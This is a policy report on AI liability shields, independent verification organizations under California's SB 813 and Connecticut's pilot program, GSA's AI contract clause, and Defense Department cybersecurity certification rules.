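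Under SB 813, if a certified system hurt someone, the company could have used its certificate as an affirmative defense against any claim except intentional misconduct. The law firm Pillsbury called this a "certification shield." It would have been stronger than Ohio's defense for data breaches, which requires a company to prove in court that its security program conformed to a framework. In California, a private certifier would have settled that question in advance, and the company would only have had to show that its certificate was valid at the time of the injury.

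The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) reads the defense as covering both the developer of a certified system and the companies that deploy it. In its example, a company notices serious safety problems in certified self-driving software but puts the cars on the road anyway, and one kills a pedestrian. Under this reading, the family could hold neither the company nor the developer liable.

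At the committee's hearing on April 29, 2025, McNerney agreed to replace the defense with a rebuttable presumption that protected only developers, and the committee approved the bill 10 to 0. According to the California Senate Committee on Appropriations' *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025), the court would presume that the developer of a certified system had used reasonable care. Any admissible evidence that the court found contrary to the presumption could overcome it.

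That presumption would have helped developers very little. A negligence claimant would bring such evidence anyway, and strict product liability claims don't depend on carelessness. The Appropriations Committee thought the presumption could make trials more complex, with staff costs of about $10,500 per court day. The committee heard the bill on May 12, 2025, but did not send it to the full Senate until January 22, 2026.

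### Private regulators that compete

The bill drew on regulatory markets, an idea that Gillian Hadfield, now a professor at Johns Hopkins University, developed with Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic. In their model, the government decides what outcomes AI companies must achieve, such as a maximum accident rate. It then licenses private regulators, which design the tests and rules for achieving those outcomes. Each AI company must buy oversight from a licensed regulator of its choice. The regulators compete to meet the government's targets more cheaply or effectively, and can lose their licenses if they miss them.

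The approach is attractive because a private body can hire specialists and change its tests much faster than an agency can rewrite its rules. Fathom, the nonprofit that sponsored SB 813, compares it to financial auditing and product safety certification. Fathom is funded by philanthropists and takes no corporate donations, but it had a stake in the bill because it hoped to become one of the certifiers.

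SB 813 differed from the theory in two important ways. First, certification was voluntary, so the bill used the liability shield to give companies a reason to buy it. Second, the state did not set the outcomes. Each certifier would write its own plan for "acceptable mitigation of risk," which the attorney general could accept or reject but not modify. The May 2025 version told the attorney general to set minimum requirements for the plans, which would have helped if those requirements had included measurable targets.

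### Auditor shopping and victims' claims

The California Senate Judiciary Committee warned of a "race to the bottom." Certifiers that compete for clients have a reason to lower their standards, and a company whose model failed one certifier's tests could try another.

In theory, the government's targets prevent this, because a lax certifier's clients would cause too many accidents to meet them. That could work well for car crashes, which are common enough to count, but it would work badly for rare catastrophes, because a careless certifier might go years without one and look as good as a careful competitor.

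As safeguards, the bill set a certifier's designation to expire after three years and let the attorney general revoke it earlier if a certified system caused significant harm or if new technology made the certifier's methods obsolete. A group of academics and civil society experts argued that independent experts could set strong standards while remaining accountable to government leaders. But the committee questioned whether the attorney general's office could monitor the certifiers, which were also supposed to audit their own independence. Fathom expected only a handful of organizations to qualify, which would make it harder to shop around among certifiers but would also limit the competition that was supposed to improve their work.

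The Consumer Attorneys of California, a group of victims' lawyers, objected, pointing out that courts can already consider whether a company followed good safety standards. The group argued that injured people should not lose their claims because a certifier's standards were poor.

This objection is hard to answer. A company with a convincing certificate could show it to a jury without any new law, so the shield would matter most where the jury would otherwise have found the company careless. The best reply is that companies may not pay for a demanding assessment if they can't predict how a jury will treat it. The Reason Foundation's *California's Senate Bill 813 is a novel approach to AI safety* praised the bill's 2025 version for offering a predictable framework, but warned against settling too early what the rules should be and who should certify good faith.

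The committee also worried that a certified developer would have little financial reason to look for new dangers beyond what the certifier required. A company using the system might avoid investigating it, because knowing about a danger could make a later injury look intentional.

### From certificate to evidence

McNerney rewrote the bill on January 5, 2026. Under the new version, a new state commission would designate the certifiers, now called independent verification organizations (IVOs). A January Senate floor analysis lists no defense or presumption among the bill's provisions, although its cost estimate still describes the one in the earlier version. TechNet, a technology trade group, complained that the bill now lacked "clear incentives." The Senate passed it 31 to 7 on January 27.

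By June the proposed commission's job had grown to include writing minimum standards for complying with California law and advanced standards for systems that went well beyond it. The California Chamber of Commerce doubted that seven commissioners could judge technical standards for fields as different as health care and transportation. On August 24 legislators removed the commission and both sets of standards from the bill.

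| Version of SB 813 | Who oversees the verifiers | Effect in an injury suit | Protection against outdated methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | Attorney general | Affirmative defense, except for intentional misconduct | Designations expire after three years; the attorney general can revoke one for obsolete methods |
| May 2025 | Attorney general | Rebuttable presumption that the developer used reasonable care | Same as March |
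| January 2026 | New state commission | No defense or presumption | Commission compares standards and reports every two years |
| June 2026 | New state commission | No defense or presumption | Commission reviews standards and criteria at least once a year |
| Signed September 2026 | Government Operations Agency | An audit is relevant but not conclusive | Agency reviews its criteria "regularly" |

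The final text, chapter 179 of California's 2026 statutes, gives the Government Operations Agency until January 1, 2028, to publish its criteria for IVOs. Applicants must describe the benchmarks and methods they propose to use, and the agency must consider their expertise and their independence from the companies they assess. Companies do not have to hire an IVO. If they do, the IVO can charge market rates, but its fee cannot depend on the result.

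On liability, the law provides that an audit performed under "a standard identified under this chapter" is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a suit over harm from AI. This is close to what the victims' lawyers wanted, because it treats the audit as ordinary evidence of reasonable care, which a court could usually have considered anyway. If an audit finds a danger and the company ignores it, the report could also help claimants, as in the Tennessee minivan case.

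It is unclear which standards count as "identified." In July the bill still required a commission to publish standards, and this clause covered audits that followed them. The final law no longer requires the state to write standards, and the clause refers to "identified" ones instead. The agency must still "identify and consider" existing standards when it writes its criteria for IVOs. If it lists the AI RMF or ISO/IEC 42001 there, a company could argue that an audit against either one qualifies. The argument probably wouldn't change much, since a judge could admit the audit without it.

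The law sets no interval for the "regular" reviews. The bill required annual reviews until July, when the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection proposed the looser wording so that the commission would not be constantly reviewing its growing body of work. The final law keeps that wording, although it no longer includes the commission or most of that work. It also no longer lists obsolete methods as a reason to remove an IVO, but the agency could still act against one with outdated tests by questioning its competence.

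Lock-in is nonetheless unlikely under SB 813, mainly because the law gives standards little legal force. An IVO can also change its tests without waiting for the legislature, and it must report annually on its methods. The law could have more effect through SB 53, which requires large frontier developers to follow their own published frameworks. A developer that promised in its framework to use a state-designated IVO would have to do so until it changed the framework.

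### AB 1405 and the registry of auditors

Newsom signed a companion bill, AB 1405, on the same day. Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) reports that the Government Operations Agency must set up a registry of AI auditors by January 1, 2029. From then on, only registered auditors can perform a "covered AI audit," which checks the internal controls a company needs to comply with state law. Registration is compulsory for anyone doing this work, unlike IVO status, which is an optional mark of expertise in assessing risk.

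The registry responds to a complaint from business groups. In a letter about AB 1405, the Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and two other trade groups called the AI auditing industry "virtually non-existent" and said it was short of audit procedures and rules for auditors' conduct. Legislators had repeatedly proposed mandatory AI audits, but no such proposal had become law in California by July 2026.

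WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026) reports that in September Newsom signed SB 1119, which requires independent child safety audits of companion chatbots, the day after he signed the two auditing bills. SB 1119 will probably give registered auditors some of their first legally required audit work, while SB 813 gives them no comparable source of customers.

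### The case for international standards

The Business Software Alliance, the software industry's main trade group, opposed SB 813 even after the August amendments. Its August 25 letter to the senator, *SB 813 (McNerney) California Artificial Intelligence Standards and Safety Commission* (2026), argues that companies develop and sell AI across borders and need standards that work everywhere. A joint ISO/IEC committee has already published more than 20 AI-related standards. The group would rather have California rely on such standards, and on established systems for accrediting auditors, than create its own designation.

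The group had good reason to worry about the quality of IVOs. SB 813 does not require them to have minimum experience, accreditation or independently validated methods, yet customers and juries may take the state's designation as a sign of quality. It also predicted that companies would feel pressure to buy audits as protection against lawsuits, and asked for a clause barring claimants from using the lack of an audit to establish negligence. The final law creates no liability "solely for failure to comply with a standard," but a claimant could still cite the missing audit alongside other evidence.

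The case for relying on international standards is weaker on safety. A company can earn an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate while accepting a lot of risk. International standards also take years to write. The Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, supported SB 813 because a standing commission could update safety standards more easily than a legislature could amend technical rules in a statute. The legislature removed the commission from the bill less than two months later.

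SB 813 partly accommodates the trade group by directing the agency to align its criteria with existing audit standards "to the extent practicable." The industry was also divided. The letter lists OpenAI as a member of the group, but on the day of the signing OpenAI announced its support for both SB 813 and AB 1405 and called for mandatory national safety requirements.

### Which states have IVO laws

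Two states, Connecticut and California, have enacted laws to recognize IVOs. WilmerHale also counts Virginia, while *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from the Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, calls SB 813 the first such law in the nation.

Virginia's HB 797 began as a bill to license IVOs, according to VPAP's *HB797* (2026), but lawmakers reduced it to a study. The Virginia General Assembly's *An Act to direct the Joint Commission on Technology and Science* (2026) only orders the commission to evaluate whether an IVO framework would be feasible and to report by November 1, 2026.

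Connecticut acted before California. In May 2026 it enacted a pilot program as part of SB 5, a broad AI law, and then replaced it with a similar one in HB 5222. *OLR Bill Analysis sHB 5222* (2026), from the Connecticut legislature's research office, explains that the state can approve up to five IVOs. The program runs from October 1, 2027, to March 31, 2031. Neither state has recognized an IVO yet, and California's criteria are not due until 2028.

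In Connecticut, verified companies can use their verification as evidence when a private party sues over an injury or property damage, but only if the state approved the IVO to assess that type of harm. They lose this benefit if they acted recklessly, misled the IVO or failed to make a correction it required. Verification is not admissible when the attorney general or a state agency brings the case.

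Under Connecticut's program, each organization applying to be an IVO proposes its own definition of acceptable risk, along with measurements and targets, and explains how its methods align with guidance from bodies such as NIST and ISO. The state then decides whether to approve the applicant. This requirement is more precise than anything in the AI RMF, because the IVO has to name a number that a model can fail to reach. Fathom describes the program somewhat differently, with the state setting the safety goals and IVOs checking whether companies meet them. But unless the state rejects weak targets, the IVOs will effectively set the goals as well.

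Connecticut must evaluate the pilot by December 31, 2028, 15 months after it begins. That should be enough time to see whether companies take part, but probably not enough to learn whether verified systems cause less harm.

### Other shields and federal plans

Several other proposals would protect AI companies from lawsuits or rely on private verification.

| Proposal | What it would excuse | Condition | Status in December 2026 |
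|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois, Maryland and Vermont bills | Product liability claims | Following a recognized risk management framework | Proposed in 2026; none appears to have become law |
| RISE Act, US Senate | Developers' liability for errors when professionals use their AI to serve clients | Publishing technical documentation and keeping it current | Introduced in June 2025; not enacted |
| Great American AI Act, US House | No excuse from injury suits among its reported terms | Not applicable; large frontier developers would have to hire a licensed IVO | Discussion draft, released in June 2026 |
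| Self-regulation plan | Nothing by itself | None in law | AI executives endorsed it in September 2026 |

The three state bills Fryc describes are closest to the Ohio model because they would apply to suits by injured people. A defense based on careful management could defeat a strict liability claim that the victim would otherwise win, even if the company had chosen a very high risk tolerance under the AI RMF.

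Senator Cynthia Lummis's Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise (RISE) Act is narrower and would cover AI that professionals such as doctors and lawyers use in their work. If a doctor relied on an AI system that missed a tumor, the patient could still sue the doctor for malpractice. The patient generally could not sue the developer if it had published documents explaining how the system works and where it fails. The shield would not cover recklessness or fraud.

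The bill's reasoning is that a trained professional who knows a tool's limits is well placed to catch its mistakes. That is sensible when the doctor can check the result, but less so when the system is useful because it finds things doctors miss. The bill does not depend on NIST or ISO, so it carries little risk of locking in an old framework, but it also does not require the developer to meet any particular level of safety.

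The Great American AI Act would use independent verification organizations (IVOs) without offering a liability shield in return. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released the draft. According to a summary by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, a federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation would license IVOs and could suspend or revoke their licenses. Large frontier developers would have to hire an IVO twice a year and give it access to staff and unredacted records. The center could refer problems to the attorney general for enforcement.

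These IVOs would check both whether a developer complied with the act and whether its safety framework was adequate, while Illinois auditors need only check compliance. The draft is also closer to Hadfield and Clark's theory than SB 813 was, because developers would have to buy an IVO's services and the government could discipline these private regulators. Developers could still choose a lenient IVO, but an IVO that approved weak frameworks would risk its license.

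In late September 2026 the heads of leading AI companies went to Washington to endorse a very different approach, which WilmerHale describes as a federal vision, shared with President Trump, that favors industry self-regulation over government oversight. Such a plan would not protect the companies from lawsuits unless Congress also overrode state law. If the companies adopted common safety practices under it, claimants could cite those practices against a company that fell short. A company that followed them would have useful evidence of reasonable care, but under Judge Learned Hand's rule in the tugboat case a court could still find that the whole industry had done too little.

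## Civilian government purchasing rules for AI

The federal government can set conditions for AI companies without a new statute by refusing to buy from those that don't accept them. In 2023 members of Congress tried to use this power to spread the AI RMF, but their bill failed. The contract clause that the General Services Administration (GSA) adopted in the fall of 2026 instead protects government data, limits foreign control of AI and calls for vendors to make their systems accurate and objective. GSA negotiates contracts that agencies across the government use, so its clause can reach a large share of federal AI purchases.

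### How a purchasing rule binds a company

A presidential order on purchasing binds agencies, not their suppliers. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees the agencies for the president, then usually instructs them in a memorandum. An agency such as GSA then writes a clause, which binds companies once they sign a contract that includes it.

GSA can add a new clause faster through a class deviation than through formal rulemaking. A class deviation lets its staff depart from the published purchasing regulations for a whole class of contracts. In its current overhaul of those regulations, GSA (2026) allows deviations to add language that an executive order or OMB memorandum requires. For example, after a March 2026 order on contractors' diversity programs, GSA (2026) told its staff to start adding a matching clause to open solicitations on April 27.

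Agencies often buy AI through a middleman. A consulting firm might sell an agency a chatbot that runs on another company's model. The agency has no contract with the model's developer, so it requires the consulting firm to pass certain terms on to its suppliers, a practice lawyers call flow-down.

If a vendor breaks the terms, the agency can terminate the contract for cause, which can count against the vendor when it bids for other federal work. GSA can also act across its whole catalog. GSA's *Upcoming RGO Acquisition Changes* (2026) warns vendors that GSA may take a product off sale while it investigates a risk, and may decline to extend a contract if the vendor cannot fix the problem.

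A false statement can cost a company far more than a lost contract. Under the False Claims Act, a company that makes a false claim for federal money, either knowingly or with reckless disregard for the truth, owes three times the government's loss, plus a penalty for each claim. Employees who know about the fraud can sue on the government's behalf and keep part of the money recovered. But in *Universal Health Services v. Escobar* (2016), the Supreme Court held that a false statement about compliance violates the Act only if it matters to the government's decision to pay, so the case is weaker if the agency learned of the violation and kept paying.

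The False Claims Act is easiest to enforce when a vendor's promises are precise. If a vendor certifies that it has deleted an agency's data but still has a copy, the certification is false. A statement that its risk program is consistent with the AI RMF would be hard for the government to disprove, because the framework leaves so much to the vendor. A vendor that made this statement without any program would still take a serious risk.

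### From the AI RMF to ideological neutrality

The Federal Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Act would have made the AI RMF part of federal purchasing. Senators Jerry Moran and Mark Warner introduced it in November 2023, and a House version followed in January 2024. The bill would have required agencies to use the framework themselves. It also called for standard contract language that would require suppliers to act consistently with the framework and give agencies enough access to the suppliers' data and models to test them. Neither chamber passed the bill before that Congress ended in January 2025.

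The testing access might have mattered more than the framework, because an agency can find out how well a model works by testing it.

OMB took a softer approach in its 2024 memoranda. M-24-10, issued in March, covered AI that could affect people's rights or safety. Agencies had to assess its impact, test it under realistic conditions and monitor it afterward. OMB mentioned the AI RMF only as a source of further good practice. In M-24-18, issued in September, OMB told agencies to negotiate for documentation, data protection and the freedom to change vendors when buying AI. That memo applied to new solicitations from March 23, 2025, but the Trump administration replaced it 11 days later, on April 3.

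OMB's replacement memoranda, M-25-21 and M-25-22, kept parts of the old policy. M-25-21 still requires agencies to test "high-impact" AI before using it, assess its effects and provide for human oversight. M-25-22 directs agencies to bar vendors from training commercial models on nonpublic government data without consent, and to favor American AI. Neither memorandum makes conformity with the AI RMF a condition of sale. The practices that outlasted the change of president were specific tasks that OMB had written into its own instructions, and they did not depend on the framework.

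In July 2025 Trump added a condition with his order "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government." Agencies may buy large language models (LLMs), the technology behind chatbots, only if the models meet two "unbiased AI principles." These are truth-seeking, which includes accuracy and admitting uncertainty, and ideological neutrality. If an agency terminates a contract because the vendor violated these principles and didn't fix the problem, the vendor must pay to decommission the system.

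OMB's implementing memorandum, M-26-04, followed in December 2025. Under it, agencies ask vendors for an acceptable use policy, a model card or similar description of the system, guidance for users and a way to report bad outputs. Agencies had until March 11, 2026, to update their purchasing policies.

| Document | What a vendor has to do | Role of the AI RMF | Main risks covered |
|---|---|---|---|
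| Federal AI Risk Management Act (never enacted) | Act consistently with the AI RMF and give agencies access for testing | The central requirement | Whichever risks the vendor identifies under the AI RMF |
| OMB memoranda of 2024 (replaced in 2025) | Supply documentation and protect data, on terms each agency negotiates | A source of good practice | Harm to rights or safety, misuse of data, dependence on one vendor |
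| M-25-21 and M-25-22, April 2025 | Keep nonpublic government data out of commercial training without consent; support the testing of high-impact AI | No duty to follow it | Failures in high-impact uses, misuse of data, dependence on one vendor |
| Neutrality order and M-26-04, 2025 | Meet the two principles and supply documents about the model | No duty to follow it | Inaccuracy and ideological bias |

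The AI RMF also treats harmful bias as a risk, but mainly in the sense of systems that are unfair to groups of people, whereas the order is about chatbots that slant their answers to suit a political cause. A vendor could do excellent work on unfairness to groups and still have nothing to show an agency that asked about political slant.

### Three versions of the GSA clause

GSA released the first draft of its clause, GSAR 552.239-7001, in March 2026. The draft, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), mentioned the AI RMF once, in a list of documents that a vendor had to supply on request. The vendor's system documentation had to be "consistent with" the framework's guidelines, the unbiased AI principles and federal transparency requirements. A system card, the report that developers commonly publish with a new model, could serve as this documentation. The draft did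 not require the vendor to run a risk program based on the AI RMF.

The unbiased AI principles had much more force. A vendor had to make "commercial efforts" to meet them, and was liable for decommissioning costs if the agency terminated the contract over them. No other breach carried that liability. *GSA AI procurement rules would introduce new disclosure and use rights requirements*, by the law firm Gibson Dunn, describes the draft as part of a broader push by the administration to use contract terms to influence how companies design and govern AI.

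The March draft also let the government test a vendor's system at any time with its own benchmarks for bias, truthfulness, safety and "unsolicited ideological content." The government did not have to disclose the benchmarks. Agencies could thus have set a passing score, which the AI RMF lacks, but vendors might never have learned what it was.

GSA published a revised draft on June 17 and asked for comments by August 3. GSA's *General Services Acquisition Regulation; Acquisition of Information and Communication Technology* (2026) cites the issue's complexity as the reason for consulting again before taking further action. The draft divided AI suppliers into four roles, each with its own flow-down clause: the developer that trains the model, the operator that hosts it, the integrator that adapts it and the service provider that delivers the finished product. Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed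 AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) describes the roles as aligned with AI RMF 1.0.

GSA issued the final version as a class deviation at the end of September. Contracting officers could use it immediately, before it took effect on October 19, according to Will (2026), in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*. GSA still plans a formal rulemaking with another round of public comment, but has not announced dates. It planned to add the clause to the Multiple Award Schedule, its main catalog of negotiated contracts, on November 6.

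The final clause drops the four roles. The law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* shows one way a NIST document does affect a vendor's duties. The clause defines open-source components by how NIST SP 800-53, a catalog of security controls, treats open-source software. Vendors need not pass the clause's foreign-control terms on to suppliers of those components. The reference is static because it names the fifth revision.

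| Issue | March draft | June draft | Final clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| When it applies | Any contract for AI capabilities | An LLM will process government data, with some exceptions | The government is buying a product in which an LLM is a material feature, and the LLM receives or produces government data |
| Suppliers | The vendor answers for all of them | Separate terms for four roles | Terms pass to subcontractors that handle government data; the vendor must use "best efforts" to vet them |
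| Foreign AI | Banned, including components | Vendors must "maximize" use of US-controlled LLMs | Foreign-control terms remain, but need not pass to fully open models or open-source components |
| Accuracy and neutrality | "Commercial efforts" to meet the unbiased AI principles | The vendor "must ensure" that the LLM follows them | "Reasonable efforts" toward accuracy and objectivity |
| Decommissioning costs | No cap | A cap that each contracting officer fills in | At most 25% of the order |
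| AI RMF | Named in the documentation terms | Reflected in the four roles | The four roles are gone |

On an order worth $2 million, a vendor would owe no more than $500,000 for decommissioning, even if removing its system cost the agency $800,000. The cap does not limit what the vendor might owe under the False Claims Act.

Procurement has therefore done little to make the AI RMF binding. It has done more for the administration's priorities, although the strictest neutrality terms were dropped after comments. The parts of the clause with the clearest legal force cover data, such as the duty to report a material violation within 72 hours. This is unsurprising, since agencies have long experience with data security terms and can often check whether a vendor has obeyed them.

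Some of the terms are relevant to advanced AI. A vendor must tell the government within seven days about a material change that significantly weakens a model's safety guardrails. The government can still test for "safety," and it can suspend an LLM at any time, whereas the June draft allowed suspension only until the vendor resolved the problem. The March draft required systems that act in several steps to summarize those steps and their decision points, which would help an agency find out what an AI agent had done. But GSA does not define "safety," and the published terms set no limits on dangerous abilities such as helping to build weapons, so each agency could decide whether to test for those risks.

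### The Anthropic dispute and the March draft

The first draft came out days after the government broke with Anthropic. The company had refused to let the Pentagon use its model, Claude, for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for "all lawful purposes" and argued that a supplier should not decide which lawful operations the military may carry out. In late February 2026, President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and the Defense Department labeled the company a supply chain risk. Anthropic challenged these actions in court in March.

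Two terms in GSA's March draft would have settled the same dispute in the government's favor at civilian agencies. One would have given the government an irrevocable license to use the AI system for "any lawful Government purpose" during the contract. The other would have barred the system from refusing a request because of the vendor's "discretionary policies." The neutrality order required neither term. Burr & Forman's *GSA Releases Draft AI Clause Ahead of Upcoming MAS Refresh* (2026) describes the draft as following the government's "very public breakup" with the company.

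That establishes the order of events but not the cause. The draft's title includes the date February 2026, and Alston & Bird date the first version to January, though other law firms give March. OMB's March 11 deadline would also explain the timing. Most of the draft covers matters OMB had already told agencies to address, and another Wiley alert, *GSA Delays Rollout of AI Procurement Terms and Conditions* (2026), treats it as carrying out M-25-22. The Defense Department had decided in January, before the dispute reached its peak, to seek "any lawful use" terms in its own AI contracts. Most likely, the dispute and the two terms came from the same policy. The dispute may have made GSA more eager to include the terms, but there is no direct evidence of that.

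The June draft limited the license to the purposes and scope of each contract, and to features that the vendor already sells commercially. The final clause still overrides any vendor policy that conflicts with it. A vendor that wants to forbid certain uses is therefore safer writing those limits into the contract before signing, because a term in its standard usage policy might be overridden.

The March wording could also have weakened California's SB 53, which does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a federal contract. A developer's framework might promise to block certain requests about dangerous viruses. If a federal contract barred refusals based on the developer's own policies, the developer could argue that it no longer had to keep that promise in its federal work. The draft did not require vendors to retrain their models, so refusals learned in training might have remained,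 but filters that a company adds around the model would have been much harder to defend.

### What vendors objected to

Vendors objected most persistently that they could not control the companies that make the models. *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors* (Letson, Fuentes and Delmare, 2026) noted that the June draft applied to suppliers that may have no part in the main contract. A vendor could show diligence by passing the terms on to those suppliers or by getting a signed statement that they had complied.

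In its *Comments on Proposed GSA Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001* (2026), the Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement, an association of companies that sell to the government, wrote that neither would work because the major AI providers use standard terms that customers cannot negotiate and do not issue individual statements of compliance. It suggested that GSA negotiate directly with the leading AI developers and publish a list of approved ones. This is sensible because GSA has far more bargaining power than a small consulting firm, but it would also make GSA responsible for judging the models.

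The coalition also asked GSA to accept evidence that AI providers already publish, such as FedRAMP approvals and certificates under the information security standard ISO 27001. It wanted GSA to replace the words "neutral, nonpartisan" with an "established evaluation framework" or objective criteria. The companies themselves asked for outside standards because a recognized certificate is easier to produce than proof that a chatbot has no ideology. The final clause gives vendors some relief by counting documented diligence as one way to show compliance.

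Other objections led to clearer changes. The June draft stated that an LLM "must be truthful." The coalition replied that no LLM can guarantee this, since all LLMs sometimes produce errors, and that vendors should not be liable for a known limit of the technology. GSA changed the requirement to "reasonable efforts." The coalition also complained that vendors could not judge the risk before bidding if the liability cap was blank, and GSA set the cap at 25%. The 72-hour notice requirement had covered any known departure from the clause, and GSA limited it to material violations.

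The ban on foreign AI drew protests in the spring. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement (2026) pointed out that even American AI companies employ developers abroad and use open-source components from international communities. In August, after GSA had revised its AI clause, Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia were among those still worried about losing open-source AI (Will, 2026). PSC (2026), which represents government contractors, called the flow-down terms unworkable for developers of open-weight models. Anyone can download such a model, so its developer may not know that a federal contractor uses it.

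The final clause exempts suppliers of fully open models, which are published with their code and training data as well as their weights, from the foreign-control terms. Suppliers that publish only the weights do not get the same exemption. There is a reasonable security argument for this distinction, because outsiders with the training data and code have a better chance of finding out whether a developer has built in hidden behavior, although checking a large model would still be very difficult.

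GSA said it wanted to protect government data while agencies adopt AI quickly, according to Alston & Bird. An agency's questions to a chatbot can together reveal a lot about an investigation or a planned policy, even if no single question is secret. The final clause covers such information as "government usage context." The definition resembles a test that Jessica Tillipman, a procurement law scholar at George Washington University, proposed at GSA's listening session in July.

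Tillipman said "Hallelujah" to GSA's removal of most references to the unbiased AI principles (Will, 2026, *'Hallelujah'*). She said the changes reflected how unworkable the requirement was, technically and contractually. GSA could not drop the requirement entirely because the president's order still applies. Vendors must supply documents about the principles on request, and the government can still test for "unsolicited ideological content."

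Corynne McSherry, legal director of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, supports testing for bias but doesn't know what that phrase means, and fears that officials could use it to reject vendors whose content they dislike. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology thinks the shorter text leaves less room for political pressure than the drafts did, but still leaves some. That seems right. A vendor can more easily show that it made reasonable efforts than that it was neutral, but the right to suspend an LLM at any time lets an official apply pressure without proving a violation.

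### California's order on AI vendors

In September 2023, California Governor Newsom told state agencies to draw on the AI RMF when writing guidelines for buying generative AI. This gave the framework some influence over the state's purchases but did not require vendors to follow it.

In March 2026, about a month after the federal government broke with Anthropic, Newsom signed an order aimed more directly at vendors. It gave state agencies 120 days to recommend new certifications in which companies would explain their safeguards against illegal content, harmful bias and civil rights violations. It also directed the state's chief information security officer to review federal decisions to label a company a supply chain risk, so that California can keep buying from the company if the state disagrees.

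As with SB 53, the state could hold a company to its own description of its safeguards. Under California's False Claims Act, a vendor that knowingly lied to win a contract could face heavy damages. A vendor with weak safeguards could still describe them honestly, and the state would then have to decide whether to buy. The order would improve safety most if California set minimum standards for what these descriptions must contain.

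A company can probably sell the same model to both governments, because accuracy and preventing unlawful discrimination are usually compatible and the final federal clause no longer contains the strict neutrality language. A conflict would arise if a federal official regarded a safeguard against harmful bias as ideological content. The vendor could then give the two governments different system prompts (the standing instructions that shape a model's answers) or stop selling to one of them.

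## Defense contracting and NIST security standards

GSA's AI clause mostly requires vendors to make reasonable efforts. The Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, sets far more exact rules for contractors that hold sensitive information. These contractors must meet 110 security requirements from a NIST publication, and some have paid millions of dollars to settle claims that they misled the government about their compliance. The publication covers ordinary computer security, but Congress has told the department to build its security rules for AI on the same system.

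### How SP 800-171 became binding

NIST published Special Publication (SP) 800-171 in June 2015 as guidance on protecting controlled unclassified information (CUI) on contractors' own computers. CUI is unclassified government information that must be protected under a law, regulation or government-wide policy. Technical drawings of an aircraft part are a typical example.

The Department of Defense gave NIST SP 800-171 legal force through clause 252.204-7012 of its purchasing rules, the Defense Federal Acquisition Regulation Supplement (DFARS). Contractors that handled controlled unclassified information (CUI) had until the end of 2017 to implement the standard. They also had to report cyber incidents within 72 hours and include the clause in their contracts with subcontractors that handled the information.

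The department buys from about 200,000 companies, roughly three-quarters of them small businesses, according to *Defense Contractor Cybersecurity* (2026), a report by Congress's audit agency, the Government Accountability Office (GAO). Only some of these companies handle CUI.

Many of the requirements are concrete enough that a company can fail them. One requires multifactor authentication, such as a password plus a code from a phone, when users log in over a network, and an assessor can check the login system for it. By contrast, a company can meet Map 1.5 in the AI RMF by writing down its risk tolerance.

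One weakness of the clause was that contractors vouched for their own compliance. They could also lack a required safeguard, provided they had a written plan to add it. In 2019 the department's inspector general found that contractors were not consistently implementing the requirements.

### Self-assessment scores and fraud cases

From November 30, 2020, contractors had to score themselves and file the result in a government database. A company starts with 110 points and subtracts one, three or five for each requirement it has not met, so the lowest possible score is −203. The rule set no minimum, so a company with a negative score could still win a contract, but it had to report its score honestly.

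The Justice Department's case against MORSECORP, a Massachusetts contractor, shows how inaccurate a self-assessment can be. The company reported a score of 104 in January 2021. In July 2022 an outside consultant told it the correct score was −142. MORSECORP did not correct the score it had reported until June 2023, three months after the government subpoenaed it. In March 2025 it agreed to pay $4.6 million under the False Claims Act, of which the whistleblower received $851,000.

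Larger organizations have settled too. In May 2025, Raytheon, its parent RTX and the company that had bought the relevant business agreed to pay $8.4 million over an internal system Raytheon had used on 29 contracts. That September, Georgia Tech's research corporation agreed to pay $875,000 over allegations that included reporting a false score.

*AI supply chain and security*, by the law firm Freshfields, describes a "consistent drumbeat" of cybersecurity settlements throughout 2025, and Morgan Lewis' *GovCon Update* (2026) reports another that year. For a company the size of RTX, $8.4 million is a minor expense. But a whistleblower's share of a settlement gives employees a strong reason to report false scores, and a score based on 110 listed requirements is precise enough to disprove.

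### Certification and its three levels

Fraud cases punish false claims after the fact. The Defense Department created the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) in 2020 to check contractors' security before awarding contracts, after Congress ordered it to develop a consistent framework. Companies complained that the first version was complex and costly, and in November 2021 the department announced a simpler one.

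| Level | Information the company handles | Requirements | Who assesses the company | Status since July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nonpublic information about a federal contract | 15 basic ones | The company itself, every year | In force |
| 2, self-assessed | CUI that is not defense-related | All 110 in SP 800-171 | The company itself, every three years | In force |
| 2, certified | Defense-related CUI | The same 110 | An accredited private firm, every three years | Suspended |
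| 3 | Critical CUI | The 110, plus 24 from NIST's SP 800-172 | A government assessment center, every three years | Suspended |

CMMC Level 2 also sets a passing score, which the scoring rule did not. A company needs at least 88 of the 110 points to qualify conditionally and then has 180 days to fix the remaining gaps, though some requirements are too important to postpone.

The department finished the rule defining the CMMC program in October 2024. A second rule, published in the Federal Register (2025) on September 10, 2025, put CMMC into contracts from November 10. Phase I relied mainly on self-assessments. Phase II, with outside certification at Level 2, was due to start on November 10, 2026. The rollout was to take three years.

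GAO warned in March 2026 that the department had no documented plan for a shortage of assessors. The accreditation body, The Cyber AB, had authorized 92 assessment firms by December 2025, and there were 633 certified assessors. Redspin's *Reforming CMMC RFI*, a submission from one of those firms, puts the number of companies that need certification at more than 100,000. Each of the 92 firms would then have to complete about 360 assessments a year, or roughly one a day.

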